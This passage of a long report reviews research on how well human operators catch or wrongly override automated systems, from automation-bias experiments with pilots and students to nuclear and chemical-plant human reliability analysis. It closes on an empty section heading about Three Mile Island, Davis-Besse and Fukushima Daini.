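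One questionnaire appears to do better. Parasuraman and two colleagues had developed a 20-statement scale of people's potential for complacency, covering everyday automation and topics such as whether cash machines save time. In 2001, Prinzel and colleagues gave it to 40 students and then tested them on the same three kinds of flight task. Those who scored above the median were worse at noticing failures of the automatic system.

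But they were also worse at steering, which they did by hand. Scores on the scale correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (about 0.6) and with everyday lapses of attention (about 0.7). The scale may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general rather than people who trust machines too much.

### Drivers who did not take over

A person supervising an automated car must keep watch through long, dull stretches and still be ready to act within seconds. In a 1999 study, 20 people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, where computers controlled the speed and kept each car close behind the one in front. On one drive the system failed, and the gap to the car ahead would shrink to ten centimetres unless the driver took over the speed control. De Waard reports in *Automatisch rijden* (Dutch for "automated driving") that half of the drivers did not respond. With only 20 people,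 the true share could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%.

The drivers may well have noticed the danger, since they later rated this drive the riskiest. Some perhaps saw the gap closing and expected the system to brake, as it always had. Their lower heart-rate and effort measures during automated driving also suggest that they had settled into the role of passenger. Either way they failed to catch the error, but a warning light would help only drivers who had not noticed the danger. Those waiting for the system to brake would need to know that it had stopped working.

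Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that later studies of realistic, safety-critical driving consistently show drivers becoming worse at detecting critical events over time. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* adds that a driver whose vigilance has fallen is likely to turn to something unrelated to driving. If so, boredom can produce the same conditions as a heavy workload. A bored driver can pick up a telephone, which then competes for attention like the tasks researchers assigned in Parasuraman's experiments, which kept people from watching the gauges.

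### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The detection rates in these experiments could be too high or too low for real operators. They are probably too high in one respect, because laboratory machines fail far more often than real ones. In the 1992 design, the system missed between 12 and 42 faults an hour. Wickens uses the term "black swan" for a failure so rare that the typical user will never experience one and does not consider that it could happen. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment and might guess that the machine will sometimes fail.

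Other features of the experiments probably made the volunteers do worse than professionals would. The volunteers in 1992 had about ten minutes of practice on each task, nothing important depended on the gauges, and nobody sat beside them to notice what they missed. Each fault also disappeared after ten seconds, whereas real faults often last longer and give the operator more chances to notice them. Someone with a 33% chance of noticing a fault in each ten-second period would notice it within a minute about 91% of the time if the chances were independent. They rarely are, because a person who has stopped looking may not look again for a long time. The crew of the Royal Majesty, for example, overlooked their navigation fault for more than a day.

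Parasuraman and his collaborators ran most of the complacency experiments described here, using similar flight tasks, so the results are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent experiments would be. The gap between busy and undistracted volunteers is more likely to hold in other settings than any single percentage is.

The vigilance decrement may depend on conditions that only researchers impose. Hancock has argued that it largely results from forcing someone to keep watching. To test whether it occurs in a real job, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed the work of 360 specialists who examined breast X-rays from more than a million women in England. The specialists were as likely to detect a cancer late in a session as at the start, even after examining 200 women's X-rays without a break of 20 minutes or more.

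The specialists also became faster and gave fewer false alarms. At the start of a session, they recalled 4.66% of women for further tests, but by the 200th woman they recalled 3.24%. For part of the study, two specialists examined the same women in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer as they went on, so the drop was not caused by easier cases coming last.

A medical database listed 608 studies of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection with time on a task, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of it in real work. Detection fell among wartime radar operators but not among 16 air traffic radar operators, and airport screeners who could work for up to an hour did as well as those limited to 20 minutes. In Norway, specialists reading breast X-rays detected about 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 cases but also gave 19% fewer false alarms, which looks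 more like a stricter threshold for flagging a case than failing attention.

These results give good reason not to assume that every professional's attention fades after half an hour. But the English specialists worked at their own pace, took breaks when they chose and had to make a decision about every woman. Supervising a reliable machine is much more like watching Mackworth's clock, because the machine sets the pace and the operator may go for hours without making any decision.

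Aviation incidents suggest that distraction also impairs monitoring outside the laboratory. Jones and Endsley examined 143 incidents, reported between 1986 and 1992, in which crews or controllers had lost track of the situation. According to Gawron, failure to monitor was the most common kind of error, and its most frequent cause was distraction by another task. Incident reports can't provide a detection rate, but the pattern resembles the laboratory results.

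One accident shows how closely distraction and complacency are related. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were trying to work out why a landing-gear light had not come on and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. The aircraft descended slowly into the Everglades. Gawron cites the accident as an example of distraction by another task, whereas Wickens attributes it to over-reliance on the autopilot. Both descriptions fit, because the crew could give the light their full attention only if they believed the autopilot was flying the aircraft.

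## Experiments on following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In several experiments, people found it harder to recognize that a machine's recommendation was wrong than to notice that an alarm had failed to sound. This is surprising, because a recommendation gets the operator's attention and only has to be compared with other evidence, whereas the operator has to notice a silent failure unaided. Wrong recommendations were apparently harder to catch because people tend to stop looking once they have been given an answer.

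To apply the break-even rule, we need to know how often people reject right advice as well as wrong advice. Most experimenters have measured only responses to wrong advice.

### Pilots who shut down the wrong engine

An electronic checklist tracks the steps a crew has completed and can recommend what to do next. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, tested one that gave wrong advice in a simulated engine emergency. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper checklist, so the advice seems to have tripled the share who made this error.

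In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised aircraft fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed without alerting them. The pilots missed 55% of these failures. They also received a false warning of an engine fire, and all of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, 67% recalled other signs of fire that had not existed.

Shutting down the engine is defensible if fire warnings are usually right and ignoring a real fire is much worse than losing a healthy engine. The false memories are more worrying, because they suggest that many pilots believed they had confirmed the warning. Several of the Vincennes crew likewise remembered the airliner at an altitude it did not reach until after the missile hit it. Investigators who rely on a crew's testimony may therefore be told about checks that the crew did not make.

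Pilots who all obey a false fire warning would presumably also obey a true one. If so, both *d* and *f* were close to zero for this warning, and the pilots added almost nothing to what an automatic shutdown would have done.

### Students who obeyed a prompt against their gauges

The 1998 experiment does not show how many of the silent failures the pilots would have noticed without automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA in the late 1990s, compared 80 students working with or without an automated aid. All of them kept a target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into the red. Half also had the aid, which announced each event and told them how to respond.

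The eight short flights included 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, gave no instruction for six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's team had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct responses when the aid was right (88 events)** | 94% | 82% |
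| **Events noticed when the aid was silent (6 events)** | 59% | 97% |
| **Wrong instructions followed (6 events)** | 65% | Not applicable |
| **Correct responses overall (100 events)** | 88.7% | 83.7% |

The silent failures and the wrong instructions both did damage, but the wrong instructions did more. Only one student resisted all six, and nearly a quarter followed every one. (The 97% is slightly flattering to the unaided students, since any button press counted as noticing an event, even the wrong button.)

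These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, so errors may have depended more on what students thought their own job was than on how accurate they thought the aid was.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested ways to prevent these errors. Training that described the two kinds of error reduced omissions. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not prevent the errors, and neither did adding a second person. This was a fairly weak test of teamwork, because the second student also had multiplication problems to work through. But professional pilots flying in pairs made similar mistakes, and some also falsely remembered seeing signs of a fire.

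### The first failure after a perfect record

Skitka's student participants saw the aid fail repeatedly. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested how people respond the first time an aid fails. Volunteers ran a simulated industrial process and diagnosed its faults with an aid that was right on every trial until, without warning, it gave one group no advice and another group wrong advice. A third group worked without an aid throughout.

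Correct advice had made people faster and more accurate. When it disappeared, they took longer and their accuracy fell modestly, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People who expect advice and get none probably realise that they must now make the diagnosis themselves, which makes this loss easier to cope with than a failure that leaves everything looking normal.

The type of advice may also matter. In his NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argued that automation that chooses or carries out an action helps more when it is right, and hurts more when it is wrong, than automation that only describes the situation. In one of his examples, some people steered a simulated robotic arm unaided, some steered it along a guidance line on the screen, and others let an autopilot follow the line. After six perfect runs, the line led into a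 table. Autopilot users did best on the ordinary runs but worst when the line was wrong. Those who steered along the line themselves did better than unaided operators on the ordinary runs and lost little when the line was wrong.

Wickens also described 48 people with air traffic control experience who used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Its first wrong recommendation steered one aircraft into the path of another. Those who also had a display of the aircraft's altitudes coped much better with the failure, and did slightly better when the aid was right. The display gave them something to check the advice against, as the independent sensors did in the nuclear alarms.

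### Wrong advice about ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings calls for a different response from ice on its tail, and the wrong one can stall the aircraft. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports a simulator experiment with 27 pilots, each of whom flew 20 approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing, and nine had a display that showed what to do about it.

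Pilots without an aid stalled on 30% of approaches. Correct information from an aid reduced this to 18%, but wrong information raised it to 89%. Wrong information did the most harm with the display that gave pilots instructions, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

These figures give another break-even point, this time against the unaided pilot. An aid that is right on a share *r* of approaches reduces stalls only if

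18*r* + 89(1 − *r*) < 30,

which means that it must be right more than about 83% of the time. This is stricter than the 70–75% often cited for automated aids in general, because following bad advice about ice cost so much more than following good advice gained.

The difference between the two displays is less certain. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter tested whether it helps to show pilots the aid's changing confidence level. This later icing experiment did not reproduce the difference. The original groups had nine pilots each, so a few individuals could have produced it. Wickens's general claim doesn't depend on this result, because a meta-analysis and other experiments, such as the one with the robotic arm, also support it.

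### Alarms that people stop answering

A false alarm can do harm later if it leads people to stop heeding the alarm. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms have usually caused people more trouble than alarms that failed to sound. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common reason for neglecting it or switching it off. They blamed designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is.

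When faults are rare, most warnings from even an accurate alarm will be false, as in the hypothetical missile-warning system. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but more missed faults. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* explains that the threshold is separate from the system's ability to tell faults from normal operation. Designers who fear blame for a missed fault have a reason to set the threshold low, and the operator then has to sort through the false alarms.

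An operator who ignores a true alarm after many false ones makes a false override. Doctors who click through prescribing alerts risk making the same error.

Some people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* discusses one explanation, which is that people expect a machine to be perfect and so underestimate one that sometimes errs.

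In Skitka's experiment, the aid was wrong on 12 events in 100 and students without it were wrong on about 16, so a student who abandoned the aid would have made about four more errors per 100 events than the aid alone. But underestimating a machine doesn't necessarily lead people to abandon it. Skitka's students thought the aid was less reliable than it was, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. In Riley's experiment, too, a third of the pilots kept using a system that was failing. Algorithm aversion is therefore worth testing for in trained operators, but it is a poor basis for predicting what they will do.

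### How often people reject correct advice

*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes ship-steering experiments that measured how often students rejected correct and wrong advice. The students had to avoid another ship, and an aid recommended which way to turn. In the first experiment, 72 students rejected 28% of the aid's correct recommendations to turn and 32% of its wrong ones. The small gap suggests that they could hardly tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. In the second experiment, another 56 students rejected about 25% of the correct recommendations and about 43% of the wrong ones.

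The students seem to have made many of the false overrides because they had learned that a ship should normally pass behind the other, which meant turning right. In the first experiment they followed 82% of correct advice to turn right but only 61% of correct advice to turn left, although the researchers had told them that the aid took this rule into account. Petrov also relied on a general belief to judge a particular case, but his judgment was correct.

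Students in the second experiment followed the aid less often on the hardest problems, where they might have needed it most. That was partly sensible, because the aid was wrong on about 41% of those problems and on none of the easiest. Showing half of the students the aid's confidence in each recommendation did not significantly change how often they followed it.

Airline pilots also reject correct advice, as the Russian crew did over Überlingen. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used European radar data covering nine million flight hours to study pilots' responses to TCAS instructions to climb, descend or level off. Pilots followed only 38% of the instructions, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow them or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, puts opposite manoeuvres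 alone at 34%.

Other measurements are much less alarming.

| Source | Measure | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Radar data** | Twelve seconds after the instruction | Almost a third |
| **Survey of 3,800 pilots** | What pilots reported | 15% |
| **Simulator** | Runs without full compliance | 32% |
| **Simulator** | Average share of the instruction's duration | 3.4% |

The survey figure comes from *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA. The simulator figures come from Pritchett and Fleming (2013), *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. Pilots in the simulator did not fully comply with the advice in nearly a third of runs, but usually only briefly. *f* can therefore change by a factor of nine depending on whether a slow or momentarily incorrect response counts as rejecting the advice. Pilots who answered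 the survey may also not have known that their response was late or too weak.

Not all of these cases were mistakes. In the survey, pilots who didn't follow an instruction did so mainly because they could see the other aircraft, and American rules allow pilots to disregard TCAS if they are sure of staying clear. Many of the aircraft would presumably have missed each other anyway. But a pilot can be looking at the wrong aircraft, and descending when told to climb can defeat the coordination between the two aircraft's systems. Pritchett and Fleming found that training improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

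### Which rates fit the break-even rule

The TCAS figures give a range for *f* but no value for *d*, because they don't show how often pilots rightly refused a wrong instruction. The 1992 and 1998 pilot studies measured responses to wrong advice, but not how often the same pilots would have rejected correct advice. The icing experiment measured stalls, which can show whether an aid was worth having but not whether the pilot improved on its advice.

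Skitka's first experiment and the two ship experiments measured both.

| | Machine errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Errors per 100, aid alone | Errors per 100, aid and person | Person helps if the aid is wrong more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skitka** | 47% | 5.6% | 12 | 11.3 | 11% of the time |
| ***Transparent systems, opaque results*, first experiment** | 32% | 28% | 12.5 | 33 | 47% of the time |
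| ***Transparent systems, opaque results*, second experiment** | 43% | 25% | 25 | 33 | 36% of the time |

Skitka's students corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors and spoiled about five of its 88 correct outputs, so they almost exactly broke even. Students in both ship experiments introduced more errors than they corrected. The first group of ship students did barely better than someone rejecting advice at random, who would break even only with an aid that was wrong half the time.

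The evidence available to the students probably explains much of the difference. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, so they could check the aid at a glance. The students in the ship experiment had only their own judgement of how two paths would cross, which the aid calculated better than they did.

These rates are rough. For Skitka's students, *d* combines silent failures with wrong instructions, and *f* includes correct prompts that they failed to act on. For the ship students, *d* is accurate only if rejecting a wrong recommendation led to a better turn. In the second experiment, ships passed about 57 pixels apart when students followed wrong advice and only about 21 when they rejected it. Either the students usually replaced one bad turn with another, or the published table has those rows reversed. If the table is right, the true *d* was below 43% and the students did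 even more harm.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording both errors from the start, as many trials of people working with modern AI do. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats, treats misuse and disuse as separate rates, which correspond to 1 − *d* and *f*.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, volunteers judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. The average volunteer did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. Nearly half, however, equalled or beat the system. An organisation that measured how often each operator followed wrong advice and rejected right advice could identify which operators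 to let overrule the machine.

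## How nuclear and process-plant risk models credit operators, and what simulators show

Psychologists can make a machine fail as often as they like and count how often people correct it, but nuclear engineers have very few real accidents to count. They instead estimate how much operators reduce the risk of an accident, using human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at particular tasks. Regulators rely on the results when they judge how serious an inspection finding is or whether a plant may change its licence. These estimates mostly concern *d*, the chance that an operator corrects a failure. Analysts have done much less work on *f*, the chance that an operator spoils something that was working, although a false override caused much of the damage at Three Mile Island.

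### From an event tree to an error probability

A nuclear risk assessment starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of the pumps that send water to the steam generators. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches at each system or human action that could still protect the reactor, with one branch for success and one for failure. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the likelihood of the outcome at its end. Suppose the pumps fail once in ten years, the automatic backup fails to start one time in a hundred, and operators then fail to start it by hand one time in ten. All three failures would occur together about once in 10,000 years. Without credit for the operators, the estimate would be once in 1,000 years, or ten times as often.

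For a routine task, the human error probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives error counts for licensed Korean crews training on full-scale simulators. The crews made 19 errors in 9,572 indicator checks (about 0.2%) and 37 errors in 2,762 simple control operations, such as closing a valve (about 1.3%).

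Nobody has such counts for most accidents, so analysts build the probability up from parts. Xing, Chang and DeJesus (2020), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, set out the method that the NRC's staff developed for this. The analyst lists the tasks that the crew must complete and considers how each could fail through detection, understanding, decision-making, action or coordination between teams. Twenty factors, including noise, training and the quality of the displays, can make such a failure more likely. The analyst then combines the chance of a mistake, *P*c, with the chance that the crew runs out of time, *P*t:

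*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*t).

A crew with a 1% chance of a mistake and a 2% chance of running out of time has about a 3% chance of failing. Much of a crew's "error probability" can therefore come from how quickly the plant deteriorates rather than from mistakes.

### Getting failed equipment to work

Analysts use the word "recovery" both for getting failed equipment to work and for correcting a person's mistake. The evidence for the two is quite different. Whitehead (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, works through an example of failed equipment at a boiling-water reactor. Part of the emergency electrical supply fails, two cooling systems are out of action, and a valve that should let in water from a third stays shut because its control circuit has failed. Engineers call such a combination a minimal cut set, meaning the smallest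 set of failures that is enough to damage the reactor core. This one has a probability of 1.65 in a million, but somebody could still open the valve with a hand crank. Whitehead estimates how much that possibility is worth:

1. Computer calculations show that the crew has 80 minutes to restore the water before the core suffers damage.
2. Walking to the valve and cranking it open takes up to 15 minutes, which leaves 65 minutes to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.
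3. Simulator drills suggest a probability of about 0.001 that a crew would still not have done so after 62 minutes, the last value in the table. Whitehead raises this to 0.0026 to allow for uncertainty.
4. The chance that the person sent to the valve fails to open it is only 0.000014, so it hardly changes the total.
5. Multiplying 1.65 in a million by 0.0026 gives about 4.3 in a billion.

The operators have reduced this risk by a factor of about 380. The drills behind the estimate timed crews as they manually operated equipment that had failed to start automatically. They are among the closest things in nuclear data to a measurement of people catching an automation failure. On the fitted curve, 78% of crews would still lack the right diagnosis after one minute, 23% after five and about 2% after 20.

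But the curve is based on only 18 observations, which extend to about eight minutes. The value for 62 minutes is extrapolated far beyond those data, and its upper 95% confidence limit is 0.04, or 40 times the central estimate. Whitehead's procedure caps the allowance for uncertainty at a factor of ten. With the full factor of 40, the same formula would give a probability of about 0.012 instead of 0.0026. Even if the true probability were 0.04, the operators would cut this risk 25-fold, so they deserve credit in the example, but the factor of 380 is much too precise.

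Whitehead also advises analysts not to extend the curves beyond the printed tables. A crew that has not thought of the right action after an hour may have rejected it, in which case more time won't help.

The crews in these drills did far better than the busy volunteers who noticed only a third of a machine's silent failures. The crews had alarms, written procedures and several people watching, and they knew an emergency was under way. The drills also timed crews overriding automatic actions that were wrong for the situation, including one caused by a false control signal. Whitehead's tables give no figure for how often a crew would override a correct automatic action.

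### Correcting people's mistakes

Analysts also apply multipliers to human mistakes. In the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, developed for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry body, the analyst considers eight ways a crew could misread a situation or procedure, then reduces the probability of error if somebody could correct the mistake. Park and colleagues cite multipliers of 0.1 for a person reviewing their own work and 0.5 for an extra crew member. Self-review would reduce an error probability of 0.01 to 0.001, and an extra crew member would halve that to 0.0005.

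The full rules give less credit than those two numbers suggest. *Improved Guidance for the Application of Recovery Factors for Human Reliability Analysis* (Presley, Grobbelaar and Gunter, 2016) shows that self-review earns no credit for six of the eight kinds of failure, including misreading data and misinterpreting an instruction. Someone who misunderstands an instruction will probably misunderstand it again. Presley and colleagues recommend crediting self-review only if a second cue, such as an alarm or a later step in the procedure, would make the person revisit the decision. They wrote their guidance because analysts had interpreted the old rules so differently that estimates for similar actions at different plants could differ by orders of magnitude.

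A check is worth little if whatever misled one person also misleads the next. Analysts call this dependence. Most still handle it with equations from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Let *k* be the probability that a checker would fail if nobody had made an earlier mistake. After an earlier failure, the probability rises to

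*P* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 for an independent check to 1 for a useless one. The table works this out for two people who each have an error probability of 0.01.

| Dependence | *a* | THERP equation | Second check fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero** | 0 | *k* | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Low** | 1/20 | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.06 | 1 in 1,700 |
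| **Moderate** | 1/7 | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.15 | 1 in 660 |
| **High** | 1/2 | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.505 | 1 in 200 |
| **Complete** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Even low dependence removes most of the benefit of a second check and makes the checker's own skill nearly irrelevant. A checker who was ten times more careful, with *k* at 0.001, would still fail about 5% of the time under low dependence, instead of 6%. To improve the check, a plant would have to give the checker different information or a different way of looking at the problem. Hospitals face the same difficulty when a pharmacist and a nurse each rely on the other's check.

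Analysts therefore need a way to choose the level of dependence. According to Presley and colleagues, the software that American nuclear utilities use sets it by how much time the crew has to correct the mistake. Dependence is high for less than 15 minutes, moderate for 15 to 30, low for 30 to 60, and zero for anything longer. More time probably helps, because it brings new evidence and sometimes new people. But treating a check as independent after an hour seems optimistic if the same people are looking at the same display, since the officers of the Royal Majesty had more than a day and never questioned their position.

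### Floors, and combinations that disappear

Multiplying the probabilities of several human errors can give an unrealistically small result. Four independent errors with a probability of 0.01 each would all occur once in 100 million occasions, but a single bad training course could cause all four. Many analysts therefore set a minimum for the joint probability of all the human failures in an accident, commonly one in 100,000 or one in a million. The minimum is a judgement about what analysts may have overlooked, and no experiment is large enough to confirm it.

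The calculation can also go wrong before an analyst applies a floor. In *How to incorporate human failure event recovery into minimal cut set generation*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2021) explain that a typical plant model contains combinations of up to ten human failures, sometimes more than 10,000 of them. To finish in a reasonable time, the software discards any combination whose probability falls below a limit. If it multiplies the human errors as though they were independent, it may discard combinations that would have exceeded the limit with dependence included. In one of their worked examples, four errors with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.0001 if they are independent and 0.0125, or 125 times higher, with dependence. The risk estimate then gives operators too much credit, and the final list of accidents doesn't show that anything was left out.

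The degrees of dependence in THERP are themselves guesses. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Rearranging the equation lets them estimate *a* from an experiment:

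*a* = (*m* − *wk*) / (*w*(1 − *k*)),

where *w* is the number of trials in which the earlier action failed and *m* the number in which both actions failed. Using data from students who started up a simulated reactor, they obtained values between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Every one exceeds THERP's figure for moderate dependence, which is about 14%.

Each result is based on only one or two students who failed at both actions, which is too few to justify replacing the old numbers. The formula also can't distinguish between a first failure that caused the second and a weak student who would have failed at both tasks anyway. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. They found that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different parts of the display, which is at least plausible.

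The NRC's newer approach drops the five fixed levels from its detailed analysis. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) ask the analyst to work out how the earlier failure changes the situation for the later action. The failure may leave less time, give the crew a wrong idea of what is happening, or use up staff and equipment. The analyst then recalculates the later error probability. Unlike a label such as "moderate", this produces an explanation that other people can challenge. Under current practice, however, analysts don't lower the error probability when an earlier success makes the next action easier.

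### What Korean crews corrected

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute analysed 223 training sessions in which working crews dealt with simulated faults and accidents (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016, *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data*). The researchers identified 140 "unsafe acts", meaning errors that could harm the plant's safety. The crews corrected 47 and left 93, or 66%, uncorrected. The share left uncorrected was almost the same for omitted actions as for wrong ones.

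Colleagues started 32 of the 47 corrections, and the people who had made the mistakes started the other 15. These counts can be roughly compared with the multipliers that Park et al. cite.

| | Mistakes left by the multiplier | Mistakes left in the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-review** | 10% | 89% (125 of 140) |
| **Colleagues, after self-review** | 50% | 74% (93 of 125) |
| **Both** | 5% | 66% (93 of 140) |

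The comparison is somewhat unfair, because analysts are supposed to use the multipliers only where they can identify something that would prompt a correction, whereas the simulator figures cover every unsafe act, including some that may have been too minor to need correcting. The sessions also left out the help that a new shift or an outside support team might bring later in a real accident. But the gap for self-review is too large for 0.1 to be a sensible general figure, and Park and colleagues agree that the multipliers may need adjusting.

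When crews corrected a mistake, they were usually quick. The average delay was 215 seconds, but a few slow corrections raised it, and the curve Kim and colleagues fitted implies a median of about a minute. Written procedures prompted 23 of the corrections, often because a later step made the crew check the same equipment again. Indicators and alarms prompted only five. The remaining 19 had other causes, such as a colleague who was watching.

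Crews were much better at correcting visible mistakes than mistaken ideas. Colleagues noticed eight of the 11 times someone forgot to operate a simple control. But crews corrected only two of eight wrong diagnoses, and both times the person who made the diagnosis started the correction. They corrected only three of the 17 mistakes that supervisors made when directing others to gather information.

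Park and colleagues compare older control rooms, which have panels of switches and dials, with digital ones, where each operator works at a set of screens.

| Type of mistake | Uncorrected, analogue | Uncorrected, digital |
|---|---|---|
| **Gathering and reporting information** | 65% of 17 | 44% of 27 |
| **Interpreting the situation** | 75% of 8 | 100% of 1 |
| **Planning and giving instructions** | 72% of 83 | 73% of 146 |
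| **Carrying out actions** | 55% of 20 | 87% of 77 |
| **Total** | 69% of 128 | 74% of 251 |

Once 12 unguided actions are left out, the analogue figures exactly match those of Kim and colleagues, so they are not independent confirmation. The digital figures are new. Digital crews corrected more of their mistakes in gathering information than analogue crews did, perhaps because they shared a large display, but far fewer of their mistakes in carrying out actions. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra task of finding the right screen gets in the way. Another possible reason is that a colleague can see someone reach for the wrong switch on a panel but can't easily see a wrong click on someone else's monitor. The plants and training scenarios also differed, so the screens may not account for the whole difference.

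In separate experiments, 36 licensed operators and 36 students each worked alone on two simplified simulators. On the more complicated one, students corrected none of their 82 mistakes and licensed operators corrected three of 27. The licensed operators therefore left 89% of their mistakes uncorrected, the same share that remained after self-review in the full-scale simulators.

### Why these figures don't measure catching a machine's failure

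The 66% comes from a count of human mistakes only, so it is not the probability that a nuclear crew misses an automation failure. Someone who closes the wrong valve usually believes it was the right one, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A crew has no similar reason to overlook a pump that fails to start, and the failure may set off an alarm. Other machine failures are harder to catch than human slips because they happen silently and no colleague is watching. Crews could therefore miss automation failures at a higher or lower rate than 66%, depending mainly on how visible the failure is.

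Park and colleagues also tested whether automation changes how many mistakes people make. Fifteen licensed operators and 15 students each ran three versions of a reactor start-up on the simpler simulator. One version was fully automatic, in another they moved the control rods by hand, and in the third they controlled the water supply by hand. The students made more errors on automated tasks than on manual ones, but the difference was significant only at the 90% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. The data did not establish any difference for licensed operators.

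The size of the effect is also unclear. Park and colleagues report a regression coefficient of 4.119 for the students and interpret it as an error probability about four times higher. In ordinary logistic regression, however, a coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 4.119 would mean odds about 60 times higher. The correlation between automation and error was only 0.094, which makes the smaller figure more believable. Manual control also takes more steps, so a manual start-up could contain as many errors in total even if each step were safer.

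The students' behaviour is more informative than the statistics. The automatic system raised the reactor's power correctly, but once it was running, the students turned to other work and many stopped watching the core temperature, which they still had to keep below 399°C themselves to avoid a shutdown. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may prevent this. They could be right, but failing to find an effect in a small group of licensed operators is not good evidence that none exists.

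### How well the predictions match real crews

A large international study tested whether human reliability analysis can predict what crews do. Teams of analysts used different methods to produce 14 sets of predictions, and researchers compared these with the performance of 14 crews in a simulator in Norway. According to the NRC's report on the study, no method consistently did better than the others, and none was consistently cautious or optimistic. Regulators therefore can't assume that the true risk is lower than a given method's estimate.

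The study also tested crews with false information. In one scenario described in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), the steam generators lost their entire water supply, and the crew's last resort was to cool the reactor directly by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. Crews were supposed to start this when the level in two of the three steam generators fell below 12%. But two of the three gauges had stuck slightly above 12% although the generators were empty, so a crew that followed the rule literally would never have started. All ten crews whose results the study counted for this scenario still started the emergency cooling within 25 minutes of the generators drying out.

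Ten catches in ten attempts is impressive, though the crews still had a working third gauge to compare with the other two. Ten successes are also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, while risk models often use figures of 1% or less. Simulator runs can show that a task is difficult, but it would take hundreds or thousands of them to show that a crew almost never fails at it.

### One in ten for answering an alarm

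Chemical plants and refineries usually use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often a hazard arises and multiply that frequency by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. They commonly assume a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm. If a tank would overfill once a year without safeguards and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, adding an alarm and an operator reduces the expected frequency of overfills from once in 100 years to once in 1,000.

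The figure is a convention that applies only if the operator has a clear alarm, a known response and enough time, typically at least ten minutes. The alarm must also work independently of whatever has failed. If one faulty level sensor controls both the filling and the alarm, the alarm won't sound and the operator should get no credit. To claim a much lower failure probability, the plant generally has to design and test the alarm as a safety system.

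A one-in-ten chance that the operator fails is plausible under those conditions. On Whitehead's curve for nuclear crews who had to operate failed automatic systems by hand, the probability that a crew has not yet reached the right diagnosis falls to 0.1 after about nine minutes. But those were trained teams in a known emergency, and an operator working alone might do worse. If the true figure were 0.5, the tank would overfill once in 200 years instead of once in 1,000.

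A flood of alarms can invalidate the assumption. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. An engineer who had credited each important alarm as a separate safeguard would have counted the same two overloaded operators many times.

### Three Mile Island, Davis-Besse and Fukushima Daini

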